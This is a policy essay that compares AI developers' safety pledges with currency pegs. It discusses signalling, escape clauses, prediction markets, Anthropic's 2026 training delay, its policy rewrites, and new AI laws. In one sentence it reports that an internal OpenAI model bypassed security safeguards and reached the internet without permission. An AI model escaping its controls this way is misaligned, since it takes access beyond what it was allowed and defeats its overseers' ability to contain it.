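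The record is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The four leading developers that loosened their pledges to pause also reversed their bans on military uses. Each company may have loosened its promises because another did, or the same pressures may have acted on all of them, as high German interest rates did on several European pegs in 1992. Armed forces that wanted to buy AI could approach each company separately, and each company could see what a contract was worth without a rival's example.

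The joint retreat may still have made withdrawal less damaging. The European governments that refused a joint devaluation each expected to lose credibility even if the others devalued too. But a developer that loosens its pledge after three others have done so may lose little, because customers and staff who object have few stricter companies to turn to.

The dates on which developers weaken their pledges would help to distinguish contagion from common pressure. If withdrawals spread, the next developer to weaken a pledge should be a direct competitor of the one that has just done so, and should act soon afterwards. More developers should also follow a large retreat than a small one. If common pressure is the cause, developers should weaken their pledges when that pressure reaches them, whether or not a competitor has done so first.

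## Costly defences and what market prices say about them

A government that knows traders doubt its peg can try to change their minds by doing something that quickly damages its own economy, such as setting very high interest rates. Traders may conclude that only a determined government would do this. Economists call such an action a signal.

Suppose a determined government values its peg at 10 and a half-hearted one values it at 4, and that a week of high interest rates saves the peg but does damage of 6. Only the determined government raises rates, so traders learn which kind they are facing. If the damage were 2, both governments would raise rates, and if it were 12, neither would, so in either case traders would learn nothing.

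### A defence that costs the weak more

In that example, both governments suffer the same damage. Pathak and Tirole (2006), in *Speculative Attacks and Risk Management*, describe a defence that costs a weak country more than a strong one. The government knows which kind of country it runs, while everyone else starts with a probability ρ that it is strong. Speculators ask to change S units of local currency into dollars at the pegged rate, and the government either pays out or lets the currency float. People then revise their probability to ρ′. The government wants to maximize

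W = φ(ρ′) + v(e₂)

Here φ is what the government gains from looking strong, such as votes or foreign investment. e₂ is the later price of a dollar in local currency, and v is the benefit consumers get from foreign goods, which falls as dollars become more expensive. If e is the pegged price of a dollar, paying out costs the country, in dollars,

L = S(1/e − 1/e₂)

Suppose a central bank defends a peg of one dollar per crown by buying 5 billion crowns from speculators. If the country is weak and the crown later falls to 80 cents, the bank loses $1 billion. If the country is strong and the crown rises to $1.05, the bank gains $250 million. Because a defence loses money only for a weak country, it is some evidence that the country is strong. But a weak government may still accept the $1 billion loss if it badly needs the votes or investment that a defence could bring.

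In Obstfeld's picture, each trader does better when others join the attack, but in this model that also depends on the currency being weak. A bigger attack on a weak currency makes the country poorer and the currency's later fall larger, so each trader has more reason to join, whereas a bigger attack on a strong currency makes the country richer and gives each trader more reason to stay out.

A government that wants to look strong has to avoid encouraging companies to insure themselves against a devaluation, because that would be admitting that it expected one. Pathak and Tirole think this helps to explain why countries are often so badly prepared for the collapse of their pegs. Before its crisis in 1994, Mexico replaced much of its peso debt with debt linked to the dollar. Thailand gave tax breaks that encouraged borrowing abroad. Both policies meant that a devaluation would hurt more, which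 made the promise not to devalue look more serious.

Governments also defend pegs to stay in power. Pathak and Tirole cite a 1971 study by Cooper, which found that nearly 30% of governments fell within a year of a devaluation, compared with 14% in a control group. In Latin America, pegs were more likely to survive when an election was near, and devaluations were more likely after the election. A painful defence shortly before an election is therefore weaker evidence of what the government will do once the election is over.

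### Sweden at 500%

When Sweden's central bank raised its overnight rate to 500% in September 1992, borrowing kronor cost about 1.4% a night, or 9.6% a week without compounding. A trader betting on a 10% devaluation stood to gain about 11% before interest, so the bet was worth making only if she was at least 86% sure the devaluation would come within the week.

The pressure eased, and the central bank soon brought the rate down. But Sweden was in a deep recession and its banks were in trouble. Traders attacked again in November, and on 19 November the central bank let the krona float. By raising the rate to 500%, it had shown that it was willing to hurt the economy to keep the peg, but it could not show that the economy would withstand such rates for long. By Masson and Drazen's argument, the 500% rate may have made the peg harder to hold.

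In *Do High Interest Rates Defend Currencies during Speculative Attacks?*, Kraay (2003) studied a large sample of attacks on rich and developing countries and found no systematic link between high interest rates and whether the peg survived. Central banks probably raise rates most in the worst attacks, which could hide a real benefit in a simple comparison. Kraay tried to correct for this and still found no link. His result is an average, so high rates may save some pegs and break others.

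### Reading doubt from prices

Economists can estimate a peg's credibility from market prices. *The Simplest Test of Target Zone Credibility* (Svensson, 1991) checks whether forward exchange rates, the prices people agree on today for currency they will exchange later, lie inside the band the government has promised.

Suppose $100 costs 100 crowns today and the government has promised to keep it between 98 and 102. One-year interest rates are 8% on crowns and 4% on dollars. The one-year forward price of $100 is then 100 × 1.08/1.04, or about 103.8 crowns, because at any other price traders could make a sure profit by borrowing in one currency and lending in the other. Anyone certain that the peg would last could agree to sell $100 in a year for 103.8 crowns, then buy the dollars for no more than 102. If traders don't take that profit, they must think the peg could break. At the same interest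 rates, the three-month forward price is only about 101, which is inside the band.

A forward rate outside the band is good evidence that traders doubt the peg. But a small chance of devaluation may hardly move the rate, so a rate inside the band is poor evidence that they trust it.

Estimating the probability of a devaluation from the interest rate gap requires a guess at the devaluation's size. If crowns pay three percentage points more than dollars and investors expect any devaluation to be 15%, the implied chance of a collapse within the year is 3/15, or 20%. If they expect 30%, the same gap implies a chance of only 10%.

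Investors may also demand extra interest because they dislike risk. If this premium accounts for one of the three points, the 20% falls to about 13%.

The estimates are hard to check because devaluations are rare. Mexico held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 until it devalued in 1976. For years before the devaluation, investors demanded higher interest on pesos than on dollars, and an economist in 1975 might have concluded that their worries were unfounded. A peg with a 5% chance of breaking each year has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years, so a peg's long survival does not prove that investors were wrong to worry.

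### What option prices imply about Hong Kong

Jermann, Wei and Yue applied these ideas to Hong Kong in the study that VoxChina summarises. They used the prices of options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a currency at a set price. An option that pays if the peg breaks costs more when traders are worried that it will.

Black-Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, assumes that an exchange rate is most likely to end up near the middle of its range. But the Hong Kong dollar spends most of its time near one edge of its band or the other, because the monetary authority intervenes there. When applied to options on the Hong Kong dollar, the formula implies an average 67% chance that the currency will break through the weak edge within 90 days, even though the peg has lasted since 1983.

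In the study's model, the peg has some probability of surviving each period. If it breaks, the currency jumps to the value it would have without a peg. Jermann and colleagues estimated that probability and that value for every day from 2007 to 2025, using the exchange rate, interest rates and the prices of four three-month options. The estimated chance of a break averaged 3%.

The peg's chance of surviving the next three months fell to about 69% in August 2019, when the Chinese renminbi weakened during the trade war with the United States, and to about 50% in late 2022. It dropped again in the summer of 2025. The authority had to sell Hong Kong dollars that May and was buying them back within weeks.

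Credibility tended to be higher when Hong Kong's interest rates were high relative to American ones, and also when its banks had plenty of cash. These are only correlations, but they suggest why a defence may do little good on balance. When a central bank buys its own currency, it raises interest rates but also drains cash from the banks.

Even an average of 3% looks high as a forecast. A peg with a 3% chance of breaking every three months would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting from January 2007 to July 2025. Hong Kong may have been lucky, but buyers of options probably also pay extra for protection, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. An estimate from option prices therefore tends to make a peg look less credible than traders think it is.

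### The training delays of autumn 2026

An AI developer can defend a safety pledge by delaying its work, much as a central bank can defend a currency peg by raising interest rates. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

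Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, in the second of Amodei's essays. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

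Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other steps:

- Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Dozens had moved already.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.
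- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

Some coverage confused the training delay with the release pause. Nolan (2026) described the training delay under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but Anthropic had not started pretraining that model and had nothing to release. Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause, a separate step, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

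OpenAI's delay is the weaker signal, because even a company that cared only about its own interests would want to stop and fix a model that had escaped its controls. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic had no such reason, so q in the reputation formula (the chance that an opportunist would have done the same) should be lower for Anthropic.

The staff moves make Anthropic's delay more believable, by Pathak and Tirole's argument about consistency. A company that secretly meant to race ahead would want its senior capabilities researchers working on the next model. But Anthropic can move the researchers back, and Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment.

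The timing of the delay makes it a somewhat weaker signal. Amodei announced it alongside his proposals for legislation, and a new Congress begins in January. A developer that hopes to shape new laws has a reason to look careful at such a time, as a government does before an election.

### What each delay may have cost

Neither company has put a price on its delay, but a rough estimate is possible for Anthropic. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). If the next model would add 10% to that, a six-week delay would lose about $930 million in revenue (6/52 of $8.1 billion).

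| What the next model would have done | Cost of a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| Added 10% to revenue | $0.9 billion |
| Added 30% to revenue | $2.8 billion |
| Kept customers worth 5% of revenue, who now leave for good | $4 billion a year |

The delay looks larger as a share of Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay if its rivals didn't slow down too.

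Anthropic gives up much less by waiting 14 days. If a new model made research 20% faster, Anthropic would do in 14 days with the old model what would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so it would lose a little over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose a week. The loss from moving staff is harder to estimate. Anthropic pays these people either way, but it gives up the capabilities research they would have done.

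There is no published figure for the length of OpenAI's delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic, but gave no source. By the same method, each week of delay costs OpenAI about $19 million for every $1 billion a year that the new models would have earned.

Critics thought Anthropic's steps were too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days was. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. They may be right about the danger, but a step far too small to make AI safe can still be evidence that a company will give something up.

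### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. They closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). At first sight, the rise suggests that investors liked the delay.

Investors may have thought Anthropic was giving up little. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. This could explain why the shares didn't fall, but not why anyone would buy them.

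Investors may value safety, because an accident or a ban could cost Anthropic far more than six weeks of sales. The company was worth about $1.32 trillion that morning. A one-point fall in the chance of losing all of it would be worth $13 billion, which is several times the estimated cost of the delay but only 1% of the company's value. This could explain a 7% rise only if investors believed that the essay had cut that chance by about seven percentage points, which seems a large effect for one essay.

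Investors may instead have inferred that Anthropic's models were stronger than they had thought. Nolan reports rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts doubted them. A chief executive's announcement of extra security might then have seemed to confirm that there was something worth guarding.

Other news may instead have driven the rise, with the essay playing little part. 金融界 linked the rise to rumours of unexpectedly strong revenue in November and to an analyst's forecast that recurring revenue would grow by about 10% that month. It did not mention the essay. The shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), and the essay had not yet been published. Of the four explanations, this one has the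 most direct evidence.

An event study is the usual way to separate such causes. It compares a share's movement after an announcement with how the share would normally have moved. On 30 November the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%. If Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the index, about 14.4 percentage points of their rise that day remain unexplained. For the previous trading day, when the index rose 2.31%, the same calculation leaves 8.7 points unexplained.

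Economists normally use months of trading to learn how a share behaves, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the essay. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and fell more than 10% the next day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The following week they touched $73.85, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

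Movements like these would hide any plausible effect of the delay. A loss of $2.8 billion is about 0.2% of $1.32 trillion. If the shares' unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, detecting an effect that small would take more than 5,000 similar announcements.

Better data would help identify the larger effects. Minute-by-minute prices could show whether the shares moved with the essay or with the revenue rumours, provided the two came out at different times. Rivals' shares should fall if investors thought Anthropic had stronger models, and rise if they thought it was letting them get ahead. But OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Google earns most of its money from other businesses, so its share price may show little of either effect.

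Even a perfect event study would measure only how the delay affected Anthropic's value. It would not show whether investors expected the company to keep its word, since some might have bought shares because they thought Anthropic would quietly restart early.

### A market on whether Anthropic would pause

People have traded on a safety pledge more directly on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, they bet on whether the commitments in Anthropic's policy, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would cause the company to pause scaling for at least a month. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, set up the question after a disagreement with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The two decide the answer together and, if they disagree, ask five other people in a fixed order. The answer is no if Anthropic replaces the commitments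 with ones that are not at least roughly as strict in every way.

An early market price implied a 35% chance of a pause. The market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments* was at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. By April 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten its policy, the price was close to zero.

The price combines the chance that a model will need safeguards that aren't ready with the chance that Anthropic will then pause, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean the pledge has lost credibility. The price should be 18% if these chances are 20% and 90% respectively, and also if they are 90% and 20%, although the pledge is far less credible in the second case.

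A developer can even lower the market price by keeping its pledge. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in time to launch Claude Opus 4, so it did not need to pause. That probably explains part of the price's fall from 21% to 11%, though the company had also narrowed its security standard the week before.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training for more than a month, largely for security reasons. This probably doesn't count under the market's terms, because the company had dropped the old commitments and was acting on a new decision.

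A broader question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, has a different fault, because a pause of any length would have counted, even a few hours. It required only that a company announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

### A contract that would measure credibility

Traders could separate the two probabilities with two contracts. Contract A would pay $1 if a named outside evaluator found, by a set date, that a model had reached a capability threshold before the promised safeguards were ready. Contract B would pay $1 only if that happened and the developer then held the model back until the safeguards were ready. If A sold for 20 cents and B for 12 cents, the pledge's credibility would be 12/20, or 60%.

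The contracts would need to refer to a saved copy of the pledge, so that a developer could not change the terms by uploading a new file. If the developer weakened the pledge after trading began, contract B should pay nothing. The evaluator would need access inside the company, because outsiders cannot see a model that the developer is holding back until safeguards are ready. Real money would give traders more reason to be careful, but it would also tempt employees to trade on what they knew. A developer could also buy contract B to make itself look reliable, and in a small market this might be cheap advertising.

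These prices would also include a risk premium, which would probably make the developer's pledge look more credible than traders think it is. If a broken pledge led to a catastrophe, the winners might never collect their money or have much use for it. Traders would therefore pay less for contract A, which pays whether the developer keeps its pledge or breaks it. The price of B, which pays only if the developer keeps its pledge, would fall less, so the ratio of B's price to A's would be too high. With a currency peg, the risk premium usually has the opposite effect.

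Traders could already bet on whether Anthropic will begin pretraining its next model in January, and evaluators inside the company could confirm the date. But Amodei promised "a higher standard" of alignment and security without publishing a figure for either. If training starts on time, the company may or may not have met its standard, and the contract would pay the same either way.

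## Escape clauses, withdrawal and legal obligation

Amodei promised to delay training, and the delay will last longer if Anthropic's safety and security work has not gone well enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). That condition extends the commitment, but most conditions in safety pledges let a developer do less than it promised. Economists call a stated condition that allows this an escape clause, and they have studied when it makes a promise easier to believe.

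### When an exit makes a promise stronger

Few people believe a government's promise never to devalue, because they can imagine a war or a banking collapse in which it would. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed a simple rule for ordinary years combined with freedom to act in exceptional ones. Such a promise covers fewer situations, but people have more reason to trust it.

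Bordo and Kydland's *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) describes the gold standard as a rule that governments could suspend in wartime, provided they later resumed at the old price. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed in 1821. The United States stopped during the Civil War and resumed in 1879. Both returned to the old price. Because investors expected this, governments could borrow and print money in wartime without permanently losing their reputation. Investors could accept war as a reason to suspend because everyone could see it was happening and hardly anyone thought a government would start one in order to print money.

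Using the clause must also carry some penalty. In Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government appoints a strict central banker but can overrule him if it accepts a fixed political penalty. It would do so only after a big shock. The banker knows this, so in very bad years he gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

Obstfeld (1997) warned in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that a clause can bring on the trouble it allows for. An invented example shows how. A government intends to devalue only in a crisis. Half of all years are quiet, four in ten bring a recession and one in ten brings a crisis. The pressure to devalue has three parts:

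- 2 points every year, because the government would always like lower unemployment
- 0, 2 or 6 points for a quiet year, a recession or a crisis
- the average devaluation, in per cent, that wage-setters have already built into pay

The government devalues when the pressure exceeds 5, and then by half the pressure, in per cent.

| | Wage-setters expect devaluation only in a crisis | Wage-setters expect it in a recession too |
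|---|---|---|
| Average devaluation built into pay | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Pressure in a quiet year | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Pressure in a recession | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Pressure in a crisis | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| How often the government devalues | 1 year in 10 | 5 years in 10 |

Wage-setters' expectations prove correct in both cases. If they suspect that the government will stretch the clause to cover recessions, they ask for bigger pay rises, which makes the next recession painful enough that the government does stretch it.

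A visible trigger prevents this. If voters can tell a recession from a crisis, they can punish a devaluation in a recession more severely. If the government then devalues in a recession only when pressure reaches 6, the suspicion is no longer self-fulfilling, because pressure reaches only 5.6.

### Changing a target in advance

Promises also go out of date. New Zealand's central bank has made at least four major changes to its inflation target since 1990. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, asked whether a central bank that knows more about the economy than anyone else can safely adjust its own target. They found that it can, provided that it makes each change one period ahead and faces a penalty for missing the target:

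T = −b(π − τ)

T is the central bank's reward, which is negative when inflation, π, exceeds the target, τ, with a penalty of b for each point of excess. The bank sets both τ and b a period earlier, before firms form expectations based on them.

In the earlier example from Barro and Gordon, each point of surprise inflation was worth 2 to the government. If the penalty b is also 2 per point, the government gains nothing from a surprise. The same penalty discourages lying. A bank that privately expects inflation of 3% might announce 2% to hold down wages. It would gain 2 from the extra point of surprise but lose 2 for missing its own target by a point. The two incentives also cancel exactly in Clayton and Schaab's full model. They estimate that nearly all the promises worth making fall within five years, so a five-yearly review like the Bank of Canada's would be about right.

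The equivalent for an AI developer would be to change a threshold only for models it has not begun to train. Existing policies fall well short of that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which could mean no notice. Developers also face no agreed penalty that would make them cautious about the targets they set themselves.

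### Clauses that refer to rivals

Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors don't match them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company was preparing to rewrite in August 2026, allows this if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

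Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. Under it, the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones. This clause does not specify what event would release the company or how far it could then depart from the protocols.

A promise with an ordinary escape clause holds unless some event occurs, but the promises to delay in Anthropic's current text apply only if certain conditions have been shown to hold. One requires "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Another requires strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

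| | Can outsiders see the trigger? | Is it outside the developer's control? | What happens if the evidence is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: they can test a rival's released model but not its security | Mostly | The safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind | No: the text names no event | Unclear | The company decides |
| Anthropic | Partly: they can see released models but not what rivals are about to finish | Mostly | The promise to delay does not apply |

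None of these triggers suits an escape clause as well as war does, because the developer itself decides whether the condition has been met. A developer also influences its rivals. If it releases quickly, they have a reason to hurry, and it may then use their haste to excuse its own.

OpenAI's wording is the best of the three. If two developers both had that clause, they could not use it to lower each other's standards indefinitely, because each must stay stricter than the rival it is responding to. Anthropic's conditions are difficult to meet. If a company has three close competitors and each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all three do is only 51%. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a condition applies, and it remains free to pause anyway.

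### Anthropic's version 3.0

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly, and only in consultation with governments. The history of the gold standard suggests that this was a fairly good escape clause, because an emergency on that scale would be hard to invent.

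The second version, in October 2024, widened the escape clause. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The company also listed ways it had fallen short of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some standard techniques out of other rounds (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before reaching that level.

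By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to one of the thresholds. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 divides the old promise into steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, such as giving a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments. It would now only "strive to advance" them. The policy also introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals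 and "not hard commitments".

Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He also thought that nobody yet knew enough to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly.

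Oliver Habryka replied that the impression had come from Anthropic's own staff, who he said had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, for one, had publicly rebuked a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger answered that he had only said what the conditions were and had never said that Anthropic would not change them. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also thought the company should answer for a promise that had won it trust and recruits.

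Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules, but he still considered the change a broken promise. He argued that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it would make it harder for AI companies to trust one another or for governments to trust them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the policy.

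Karnofsky is right that the old policy had an escape clause, but Anthropic did not use it. The clause applied only if another developer was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It replaced the rule because it thought such a situation was likely. Similarly, a government that permanently left the gold standard because it expected a war could not claim to be using the wartime exception.

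The rewrite may still have been wise, since a rule that made Anthropic pause alone, only to give in later, might have done little for safety. But the critics object more to the promise than to the policy, and on the promise they have the stronger argument. If Anthropic already doubted in 2023 that it would pause alone, it could have said so when it was recruiting.

Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he had been too pessimistic if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The six-week training delay of November 2026 partly meets that condition, although six weeks is short for an extended pause.

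Anthropic has since issued four smaller revisions. In the April versions, it confirmed that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to, and gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. In a May version, it changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The July version changed the threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if AI helps to double the pace of progress. Anthropic made clear that the overall pace has to rise, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have halved the pace. The company's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not indicate. That is sensible, but the company was again redefining a trigger as its models approached it.

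The roadmap has led to at least one result with a public completion date. Anthropic's goal was to be at least as good, by 1 January 2027, at finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October. This is modest evidence because the company chose the goal and judged the result, but it does show that a softer pledge can still lead a company to do the work.

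### Why the Swiss gave no warning

Anthropic could publish its reasons along with its new policy, but the Swiss National Bank had to keep its plans secret. The bank had promised in September 2011 not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman was still calling that floor the cornerstone of its policy. The bank abandoned the floor three days later, and within a day the euro was worth little more than one franc.

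If the bank had given a week's notice, traders could have bought francs from it at the old price all week. A trader with €100 million would have received 120 million francs, worth about €118 million once the euro had fallen to 1.02 francs. The bank would have made a matching loss on every such trade. It therefore had to sound certain until it stopped selling at the old price, which is why a central bank's assurances are least reliable when traders doubt that a peg will last.

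A developer can safely announce months ahead that it will weaken a safety pledge, because no one can use the notice to make it sell anything at the old price. A developer that changes its pledge without notice therefore lacks the Swiss National Bank's excuse. Notice might still be unwelcome to the developer, since staff could leave, customers could complain and legislators could act before the change took effect. But the pledge was for those people, and giving them time to respond would benefit the public.

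### Argentina's convertibility law

A government can try to rule out such surprises by writing its peg into law. The strictest version is a currency board, such as Hong Kong's. A currency board issues local money only when it receives foreign money to back it, so it cannot print money for the government to spend.

Argentina's Convertibility Law of April 1991 tied the currency to the dollar, at a rate that soon became one peso per dollar. It required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves, which could include some of the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. Only Congress could change the rate. Inflation fell from more than 2,000% in 1990 to about 4% by 1994.

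Argentina's peg collapsed even though it was set in law. The dollar strengthened and the peso rose with it, Brazil devalued in January 1999, and by late 2001 Argentina had been in recession for three years and unemployment was about 18%. In June 2001 Congress voted to bring the euro into the peg at a later date, which showed savers that the rule could change. They withdrew their deposits until the government limited withdrawals in December. Argentina then defaulted on its debts, and in January 2002 Congress ended the peg. By the middle of that year a dollar cost more than three pesos.

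Leaving the peg was so painful partly because people had trusted the law. Families and firms had borrowed in dollars while earning pesos, so their debts more than tripled in peso terms. The prospect of that damage had helped preserve the peg for a decade, but it could not make the peg sustainable.

*Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games* (Barthélemy and Mengus, 2024) models laws, treaties and public speeches in the same way, as adding a penalty, κ, for breaking a promise. A government keeps its promise if it would gain less than κ by breaking it. The government in Barro and Gordon's model gained 4 from surprise inflation, so a κ of 5 would make it keep its promise and a κ of 3 would not. In Argentina, κ was very large, but the gain from leaving the currency peg grew until it exceeded κ.

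Barthélemy and Mengus also find that a tiny κ is sometimes enough. Banks may take big risks because they expect a rescue. They won't believe a government that swears never to rescue them, but it can credibly promise a rescue slightly smaller than the one it would prefer, and in their model this makes the risks unattractive. The result depends on choices that can vary by small degrees. A government generally needs a larger κ when the choice is all or nothing, and releasing a model is closer to that kind of choice. In Qi's race between two developers, releasing a moment before the other brings a big jump in market share, so a token penalty would not deter either developer.

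### Handing the decision to someone stricter

A government can give the decision to someone harder to tempt instead of binding itself. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In Barro and Gordon's example, inflation settled at b/a, or 4%, where a is the weight placed on inflation. If the banker minds inflation four times as much as the public, a rises from 0.5 to 2, inflation falls to 1%, and the public's loss falls from 4 to 0.25. Rogoff did not want the strictest possible banker, who would do too little for jobs after a bad shock.

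The closest equivalent at an AI company is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trustees should therefore be less tempted than the managers by the revenue from an early release.

Under the current policy, the trust approves the choice of outside reviewers and can order a review. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, so the trust can block that use of the escape clause. But the trust has no direct veto over changes to the policy itself, including changes that would widen the clause. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes,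 the board approves them, and the trust is only consulted.

The trust could replace the directors who approved such a change. That would be a drastic step at a company that has just sold shares to the public, and a threat that trustees would hate to carry out is weaker than a veto. The trust's powers can also be amended. For now, the public has little evidence of how strict the trustees are, because outsiders have not seen them refuse anything important.

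### What the new laws enforce

| Rule | What a breach costs | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it; each developer writes its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU lawmakers for the Act; the European Commission approves the code |
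| US ban on deceptive business practices | Usually an order to stop; breaking the order costs over $50,000 per violation | Congress; the Federal Trade Commission chooses its cases |
| Anthropic's trust | No fine, but directors could lose their seats | The company, by amending its governing documents |

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns a voluntary pledge into a legal duty, but breaking it is cheap. The maximum fine for one violation is about a thousandth of the revenue lost in a six-week delay, which was estimated in the last section at roughly $900 million for a modest new model. Bad publicity and the risk of tougher laws would also raise κ, but nobody can measure by how much.

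A developer may not need to break the law to abandon a pledge, because it can rewrite its framework. Zhu notes that SB 53 then gives it thirty days to publish the new text and a justification. In Clayton and Schaab's model, the central bank has to announce a change before it takes effect, whereas a developer under SB 53 can explain itself afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to list each change, and developers have left many unannounced.

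The legal duty may also apply to a different document from the one the public knows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves legal requirements to separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but cannot check it against those versions.

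New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

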